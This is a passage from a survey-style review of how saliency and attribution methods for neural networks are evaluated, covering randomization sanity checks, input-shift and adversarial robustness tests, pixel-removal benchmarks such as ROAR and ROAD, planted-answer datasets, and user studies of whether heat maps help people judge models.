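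Binder and his co-authors concluded that the test can show whether randomization has an effect, but can't rank the methods that pass. They did not reject the principle that explanations should change when the model does. In the first version of the paper, they said that researchers often overestimate the test. They are slightly milder in the peer-reviewed version (Binder and colleagues, 2023), where they warn against treating it as a primary criterion for choosing a method.

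### Revised tests

Two members of the same team helped develop two modifications to repair the weight test. *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a workshop paper, introduced them (Hedström et al., 2023), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* described them again (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024).

Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result, so a method should no longer get a good score merely because its maps are erratic.

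Efficient MPRT randomizes all the weights and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, on the assumption that a network with no learned structure should produce a more disordered map. It doesn't compare maps with each other, so it needs no similarity measure, the choice of which had caused much of the trouble. It should also catch methods that return noise, because their maps have little room to become more disordered, and methods that return the image regardless of the weights, because their maps don't become more disordered at all. The objection about intact lower layers no longer applies, since no trained layers remain.

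Hedström and her co-authors report that the new versions give more reliable results. But neither removes the problem Yona and Greenfeld raised. On an image with a single object, a random network's map may still be orderly simply because the image itself is orderly.

### What a failure or a pass establishes

Researchers have since applied the weight test to other kinds of networks, including language models, and its outcome depends heavily on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each on three systems that find objects in photographs. They judged 15 images by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map's texture changed when the weights were randomized. A higher total score meant greater sensitivity.

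| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated Gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation thus got both the best score and the worst. It scored best on EfficientDet-D0 because that model has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the ordinary gradient. In Faster R-CNN, the maps turned into a checkerboard pattern, which also raised their structural similarity. The paper states in its text that all the methods pass, but in its captions that Faster R-CNN fails, which shows how much a verdict can depend on the threshold for passing.

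Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failed weight-randomization test shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. In this view, the failure does not show that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

A failure counts against a method only if the randomized network behaves differently from the trained one on the image, a correct map would differ between the two networks, and the comparison includes whatever the user will read from the map, such as the signs. The failure of guided backpropagation on the bone X-ray probably meets these conditions. All the weights were random, and a network that can estimate a child's age most likely relies on some parts of the bones more than others, yet the maps were indistinguishable to the eye. The failure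 of Integrated Gradients on MNIST doesn't meet the conditions for someone who uses the signed scores.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. That is fair, given the qualifications above, but methods can pass for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, made gradient times input pass by adding a competition between labels. They computed a map for every label, kept a pixel's score only if the chosen label gave it the highest positive or lowest negative score of all the labels, and set all other pixels to zero.

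This rule makes sense because a pixel that supports every label equally doesn't help explain why the network chose one of them. For a network trained on digits, a handwritten 3 was visible in the map for every label. But the rule also guarantees that the method passes the randomization test. In a random network, each label is equally likely to win a pixel, so with 1,000 labels the chosen one keeps only a few pixels in every thousand. When Gupta and Arora randomized any layer of a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, the map went almost blank. This confirms that the map depends on the weights, but doesn't show whether it keeps the right pixels for a trained network.

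A method can pass the test even if its maps rank the pixels in exactly the wrong order. If one method always ranks the pixels correctly by importance and another reverses every ranking, both have the same signed rank correlation between the trained and the random network's maps, because reversing two rankings doesn't change how well they agree.

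## Tests that change the input or plant a known answer

Randomization tests can't show which map to believe when two methods both pass but give different maps. Methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore tried changing the input instead of the weights. Some alter an image slightly and check whether the map stays the same, while others erase the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's prediction degrades. Researchers have also trained networks on artificial tasks that largely determine what the network must use, so they know roughly what a correct map looks like.

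### A shift that changes nothing

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that give the same output for every image and differ only in how the pixels are encoded. One network receives the image x. The other receives x + m, where the shift m is the same for all images, and its first layer has a corrected constant:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

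The correction cancels the shift, because w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁. The two networks therefore compute identical numbers from the first layer onwards and have identical gradients. Kindermans and his co-authors argue that a reliable method should then produce identical maps for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

A single unit with weights w = (2, 1) and no constant shows what can go wrong. For the input x = (1, 3), the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Adding (5, 0) to the input gives (6, 3), and changing the constant to −10 keeps the output at 12 + 3 − 10 = 5.

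| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (12, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (12, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Gradient times input scores the second feature higher before the shift and the first feature higher after it, although the model processes the example exactly as before. The shifted unit returns −10 at (0, 0), so the new scores, (12, 3), correctly add up to 5 − (−10) = 15. The ranking changed because the scores now compare the example with a different input, since (0, 0) in the new encoding stands for what used to be (−5, 0).

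The same cause explains their results on MNIST digits. They used a fully connected network with 98.3 percent accuracy and encoded the pixels either from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Changing the encoding changed the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, but not those from the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. An image of zeros is black in one encoding and white in the other, so Integrated Gradients had a different baseline image in each. When they defined the baseline as the darkest value in the dataset, the Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same.

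They then found shifts that defeat this baseline too. To make gradient times input produce any desired map s for one image, it is enough to choose

m = s / gradient − x

They used a hand-drawn cat as the shift s and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from how the pixels vary together across the data, was unaffected.

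A baseline set to the darkest value in the whole image can't account for a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. If the user also adds m to the baseline, the line from baseline to input moves with the data, and Integrated Gradients returns the original map. So the cat is evidence that whoever controls the preprocessing can draw a picture in the map if the user doesn't adjust the baseline, not that the method misrepresents the network. Kindermans and colleagues make a similar point about normalising the data, but they warn that such repairs work case by case, and that nobody would spot the equivalent of a cat in an explanation of an audio or language model.

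### Small changes to one image

Other stability tests keep one network and change the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the invisible change that would alter the map most:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value and the label unchanged

Here I is the map and D measures the difference between two maps. They tried several versions of D, such as how far the map's centre of mass moves, or how much of the total score ends up in a region the attacker chooses. The search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that raises D fastest, and keeps the image with the largest D that still gets the original label. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant between kinks, which gives the search no direction to follow. They therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search and tested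 the resulting image on the original network.

They attacked the maps for 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. A photograph of a trailer truck kept its label under a limit of ε = 8, which is small on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, but the maps from the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

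After random noise of the same size was added, less than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the change in the maps, because those 1,000 are a small share of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, and the overlap shrinks even when a high score only moves to a neighbouring pixel. The paper reports that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

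The explanation lies in curvature. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, but in a curved one a small change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. For a single unit g(w·x), the relative change in each score is

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, then w·δ = ε × Σ|wᵢ|. For equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 3 for ten inputs and about 390 for a colour photograph with 150,000 values. Many changes too small to see thus add up to a large one. In this one-unit model, all the scores change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. To rearrange a map, an attacker needs a model with many units whose slopes change by different amounts, such as a deep network.

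Ghorbani and colleagues say this doesn't mean the methods are broken. The gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the two results differ because the network's slope is unstable. Integrated Gradients is also working correctly, since its scores follow entirely from the network's function and the baseline. But the doctor in their example, who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, still can't rely on a map that fails when the image is changed imperceptibly.

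Some instability does come from the attribution method itself. LIME's scores, for example, can change because its patches or its random sample of masks changed. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that slight noise on MNIST digits altered LIME's and occlusion's maps considerably while the class probability barely changed, and it attributes LIME's particular sensitivity to its use of patches. Running LIME twice on the same image with fresh random masks would isolate part of this effect, because the network and the input stay the same.

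Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the two sources by redefining which inputs count as similar. Looking alike isn't enough. The logit F of the predicted class must also be close:

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

They trained a generative network for each image to produce such neighbours x̃, and scored each method by the average distance between its map for x and its maps for the neighbours. On each of three datasets, they compared a well-trained classifier with one trained only briefly. On chest X-rays, for instance, the two had accuracies of 94.5 and 76.5 percent. An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently on the two classifiers. On small colour photographs, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained classifier and fourth for the other. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers,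 and they take this as a sign that it measures the method rather than the network.

That inference is doubtful, because two inputs can have equal outputs for different reasons. For example, a model that returns the larger of two numbers outputs 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Both gradients are correct, yet the method would still count as unstable under the new measure. The condition on the logit is also loose in practice. In the examples shown, a neighbour's logit may differ from the original's by up to 5, enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150.

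A method can also easily be stable without being accurate. A map that is blank for every image never changes, so it would get a perfect stability score. In Kiourti and colleagues' own tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well attribution scores predict what happens when features are removed.

### Erasing the top-ranked pixels

To plot a deletion curve, the researcher replaces the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest with black or grey, a few percent at a time, and records the score of the original class after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should fall early, so a small area under the curve is a good result. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores pixels from the highest rank down, and the score should rise early. The blurring test that Binder and his co-authors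 compared with weight randomization was a deletion test.

With the same filler, insertion produces the same images as deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note that a method can do well with this order and poorly when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted first, or the reverse, although both orders should favour the same methods.

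A more basic difficulty is that the network was trained on whole photographs. When its score falls after pixels are removed, the image may have lost the evidence the network relied on, or the holes themselves may have disrupted the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much harm the holes do. They used a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.68 percent on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the necessary information.

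Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower its accuracy on the altered test images, the better the ranking. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the methods with two controls that do not use the model, a random ranking and an edge detector. The table gives the accuracy in percent after they replaced 90 percent of the pixels. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

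| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

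Removing the pixels that the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, though in their full results guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of random at 10 percent removal. In most cases, ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the method it was applied to. Only two methods did extremely well, and both are closely related to SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

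The signs of the scores explain part of the poor result. The rankings went from the most positive score to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as the least important, although in photographs the sign may show only whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. When the researchers squared the scores of a single map, so that pixels were ranked by size regardless of sign, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone could not explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which the researchers left unexplained. They noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

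### Retraining studies a different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and her co-authors argue that if accuracy still drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it doesn't drop, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant. The researchers account for redundancy by removing more and more pixels, since accuracy must fall sharply once all the pixels carrying the same information are gone.

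They support the reply with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

A smaller case shows why this is less decisive than it looks. Let z be a signal whose sign gives the label, and n a noise that affects all the inputs:

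x₁ = z + n, x₂ = 2z + n, x₃ = n

If each input also has a little independent noise, fitting a linear model by least squares gives roughly f = (x₂ − x₃)/2, which equals z. The input x₃ carries no information about z on its own, but the model uses it to cancel n. Setting x₃ to zero changes the output to z + n/2, and accuracy drops from nearly 100 to about 85 percent if z and n come from the same bell curve. A model retrained without x₃ uses x₂ − x₁ = z and loses almost no accuracy.

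ROAR would thus rate x₃ as unimportant, although the original model gives it as much weight as x₂ and gives almost none to x₁. The plain deletion test describes this model correctly. The artificial data with 16 features contain shared noise of the same kind, so the rapid fall in accuracy without retraining probably reflected, in part, what the model used. ROAR measures how much information about the label a retrained network can get from the remaining pixels. Low accuracy after retraining is good evidence that a ranking found informative pixels, but high accuracy is weak evidence of what the original network used.

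### What the holes give away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted this extra cue, and Rong and co-authors worked out its consequences. In their example, a network decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained network can read the answer from the hole. Accuracy stays high, and a correct map gets a bad score.

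In general, let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. If I stands for the information that one quantity carries about another, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The next is the information in the mask's shape, and the last is a correction for cases where the altered image hides that shape. If the removed pixels all have one reserved colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the correction is zero and all the information in the mask's shape is included in the total.

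A mask made from gradients or edges partly traces the object, whereas a random mask has no relation to the class. The leak may therefore be one reason the basic methods did worse than random in ROAR. Rong and colleagues report that the leak is substantial for popular methods on real data. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each hole with an estimate from the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recover. They found that the rankings then agreed much better between the two removal orders and changed little when they skipped retraining, which saves up to 99 percent of the computation.

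The shape of a mask affects the results of both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from bird photographs in two ways that involve no model. With 90 percent of the area removed, a retrained network reached 61.95 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.33 percent when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels that carry almost the same information, while a large rectangle removes entire parts of the bird.

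This suggests that simply blurring a method's maps could improve its score. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. Song and his co-authors blurred the maps from nine methods and controls on three datasets at three levels of removal. Their Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods.

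*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives another example of this effect. On a set of small photographs, its new method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in ROAR, but matched it once the new method's maps were smoothed. Smoothness may also explain part of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. It can't explain all of it, since the location of a compact mask still matters, but ROAR can't separate the two influences. Song and colleagues recommend keeping the test and reporting the smoothness of the maps along with the scores.

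Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both problems by ranking patches instead of single pixels. They divide the image into a grid of, say, 16 patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the logit falls. A method scores well if the sum of its attributions in each patch ranks the patches in the same order. Before the test, they train the network a little further on images, half of which have one random patch missing. This makes the network familiar with missing patches, and because a missing patch's position doesn't depend on the content of the image, it reveals nothing about that content. The extra training barely affected ordinary performance. ResNet-50 went from 76.12 to 76.92 percent.

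This network is still slightly different from the original, but every method is tested on the same one. The larger limitation is that the test judges methods against the effect of deleting each patch alone, which is occlusion. It therefore favours methods that agree with occlusion, even where occlusion underrates features that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore combinations of patches and argue that any standard simpler than the network itself has to leave something out. They also found that signed scores often beat absolute ones, whereas in ROAR, squaring the scores, which removes their sign, improved the results. Which kind of score is better evidently depends on the test.

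### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can also get around the lack of a known correct answer by deciding in advance what the network will use. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, known as BAM. They pasted objects such as dogs onto photographs of scenes such as bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Both networks received the same pictures, so a good method should give the dog's pixels more importance for the object network than for the scene network. Yona and Greenfeld later used a similar contrast in their custom tasks.

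BAM also compares pairs of inputs. If dogs appear equally often in every kind of scene, they don't help tell scenes apart, so a map for the scene network should give the dog less importance than the background it covers. A method that highlights the dog anyway has produced a false positive, and Yang and Kim found that some methods do this more than others. Because the comparison is relative, it allows for a scene network that still responds somewhat to the dog, but it can't show whether the scores within the dog are right.

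Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, obtained a stronger guarantee by making the original content of the images useless for predicting their labels. Suppose a researcher assigns each photograph one of two labels by coin toss, then adds a watermark to those with one of the labels. On new images, a network that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time. If a network is right 98 percent of the time, it must be using the watermark, and the saliency map should show this. Zhou and colleagues used this approach to test saliency maps and two ways of explaining text models, and found deficiencies in all of them.

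The guarantee covers what the network uses, but not how it uses it. The network might respond to only one letter of the watermark, and a faithful map would then highlight only that letter. For unmarked photographs, the evidence is the watermark's absence, which has no pixels to highlight. Artificial images allow finer control. With FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset by Hesse and colleagues, researchers can delete a bird's beak or wings separately and observe which parts the network needs. But the networks learn from simple drawn birds, and attribution methods may behave differently on photographs.

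### Why a blank map is hard to beat

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in an ImageNet classifier by training it to give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger was present, such as a small patch pasted onto the photograph. They then gave 16 attribution methods images that contained the trigger and compared the maps with its true location. They used an edge detector and a blank map as controls. Even under these favourable conditions, the methods often failed to identify the trigger, and the blank map was hard to beat.

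The reason is largely arithmetic. They measured the distance between a map and the correct answer pixel by pixel, where the correct answer is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the patch covers 5 percent of the image. A blank map is wrong only inside the patch, so its average error is 0.05. Now take a map with an average score of 0.6 inside the patch and 0.1 outside. Its error is

0.05 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.115

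This is more than twice the error of the blank map, even though the patch is six times as bright as its surroundings and a person would see it at once. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a map has a lower error than the blank map only if more than half of its total score is inside the patch. For a patch of this size, the inside must be on average more than 19 times as bright as the outside.

A method may therefore point at the trigger and still lose to the blank map, only because it also spreads faint scores over the other 95 percent of the image. The error also depends on how brightly the map is displayed. Halving every score in the example reduces the error from 0.115 to 0.0825 without changing which pixels rank highest. Comparing how often each method's brightest region falls on the patch would be closer to what a user needs to know.

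Scoring below the edge detector is stronger evidence against a method, because the edge detector has to highlight some part of the image and doesn't use the network. But its sparse edge maps also benefit from leaving most of the image dark, and a pasted patch tends to have sharp edges. A method that beats both controls can locate a known trigger in an image that contains it, but someone checking a network for unknown faults usually has no such image.

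## Experiments with people who use the maps

Even a map that marks the right pixels is of no use if the person looking at it draws the wrong conclusion. Researchers have therefore compared how well people perform tasks with and without maps. These tasks include predicting the model's output, noticing when the output is wrong, and recognising a faulty model.

People might misread maps because of confirmation bias, the tendency to take whatever fits one's expectations as proof. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), when a map highlights the object in a photograph, viewers can conclude that the network used the object, as they would have, even if it used something else. This bias could also lead people to accept a wrong label. For example, if a network calls a hen a rooster and the map marks the bird's head, the map looks as sensible as it would for a real rooster. If so, people would trust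 an answer more when the map marks the object, whether or not the answer is right.

### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used text and tables instead of images. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

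The students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for new cases. Next they studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted its answers for the same new cases again. In another version of the test, they predicted how the network would respond to an edited copy of an input, before and after seeing an explanation of its original answer. The network was wrong in half the cases, so a student couldn't do well by always giving the correct answer.

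With LIME's scores, participants' accuracy on the income records rose by 11.25 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 20), from an average of about 71 percent. On the film reviews, it rose by 1 point (about −9 to 11). None of the four other kinds of explanation clearly helped across both tests on either dataset, although showing a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points.

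The LIME result is encouraging but uncertain. It is the one clear gain among ten combinations of method and data, and if the ten were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 13 percent of the time. Hase and Bansal also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gain may come from practice. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, because gains with the other four methods were only 0.3 to 5.3 points on the same records.

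One edited review shows how an explanation can fail. The network rated the original review positive but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91, so a student who trusted those weights had no reason to expect the switch.

The income records may have been easier because each score belongs to something a person can name, and people can add up a handful of scores but not the pixels of a heat map. In *CoAX* (2026), participants who saw bars for measurements such as alcohol and pH learned to judge which side had the larger total, mostly by looking at the biggest bars. Some became confused, ignored the bars and went back to judging by the feature values alone.

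*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that the usefulness of maps for images varied with the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the procedure. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. During the study phase, one group saw attribution maps, another saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of how conspicuous each part of the image was, which didn't depend on the model. One model had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves using a deliberately biased set of photographs. People who saw the control maps were worse at predicting the model's answers than people who saw no maps, so they evidently used the maps and were misled by them.

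### Noticing a wrong answer

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants whether a label from ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the network's confidence, a short definition of the class and three training images from it. Each person also saw at most one kind of explanation, such as maps from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. A control group saw maps from a separate network that finds the most conspicuous object and does not use the classifier. Another group saw the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the test image.

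A third of the test images were photographs the network had labelled correctly, a third were photographs it had labelled wrongly, and a third were photographs the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
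| Conspicuous object, without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to people's accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it by about 1 point on dog breeds. The differences between the three kinds of map on ImageNet were not statistically significant, but people shown similar photographs did significantly better there than people shown Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, the groups shown similar photographs and extremal perturbation both did significantly worse than the group shown no explanation. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent. Every group scored below that on dog breeds, including the group without explanations, so people accepted too many wrong labels even without a map.

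Maps appear more helpful when the results for unaltered photographs are weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in the full dataset. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people with maps up to 88.8 percent. But all three kinds of map, including one made without using the classifier, improved on the rule by about 6 to 8 points, so most of the benefit probably didn't come from learning what the classifier relied on. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the rule, which was right 81.1 percent of the time, while people shown similar photographs did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9 percent.

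Nguyen and his co-authors suggest that the photographs helped more on ImageNet because they can show how an object differs from the class the network chose, whereas heat maps often mark the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and photographs of lorikeets showed a distinctive pattern of blue and orange that the bee-eater lacks. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs also did better. They were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

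In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) also found that people have trouble recognising errors. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, on Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be easier to interpret. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. With ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

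In a harder task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each explaining a different class, and picked the one for the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. When the network had named the bird correctly, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps chose the right one 71.2 percent of the time. When the network was wrong, they chose the right one 26.4 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

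The maps were still informative about the network. When it misclassified a bird, participants identified the class it had predicted 53.6 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. But even a perfectly faithful map of a wrong answer shows which parts of the image led the network to that answer, so the viewer needs separate knowledge of birds to see the mistake.

### Do people trust a map because it marks the object?

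Kim and her co-authors describe people's frequent acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias. Their experiment can't show that the maps caused it, because they had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, since the class names were hidden. People may simply accept most answers from a computer, as the group without maps seems to have done in the dog-breed test.

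Nguyen's team included a group who saw only the network's confidence, and they report that explanations made people more likely to accept the network's label. On altered dog photographs, where every label was wrong, people shown a map or similar photographs tended to agree with the network more than that group did. They also cite work on text in which explanations raised acceptance whether or not the model was right.

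But this effect doesn't seem to depend on whether the map marks the object. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM map located the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared the same kinds of score with people's judgements of correctly labelled photographs. People were right to accept these labels, so confirmation bias should have made them more accurate when the map was on the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Maps of the conspicuous object should look especially convincing, but people who saw them rejected labels more often than the other groups.

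People accept too many of a model's wrong answers, and explanations can make this worse, but there is little evidence that people accept them because the map marks what they expect. Researchers could test this directly by showing different people the same photograph and label, with the map on the object for some and away from it for others.

### Recognising a faulty model

Expectations can also help. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and over 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's labels and maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

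One condition used a normal classifier. In three faulty conditions, the classifier had a randomized top layer, had been trained on random labels, or was given images of breeds that were not in its training data. Its predicted labels were visibly wrong in these three conditions, and participants rejected it mainly because of those errors and rarely because of the maps.

In the remaining condition, the researchers gave each breed its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the labels should have revealed little and the maps were the main clue. The table shows the average ratings.

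| Map | Normal classifier | Classifier trained on the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points, and most participants said the map had not highlighted what they expected. These drops are among the better results for saliency maps in any of these experiments, though Adebayo and his co-authors stress that some people still recommended this classifier. No group rated the classifiers without seeing maps, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the maps caused. People who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the normal one.

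In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well people detect spurious signals when they don't know what to look for. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told only some of them that a dog-breed classifier might rely on such a signal.

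Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for how much a class depended on a concept named in advance, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives their median willingness to recommend the model, again rated from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
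| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

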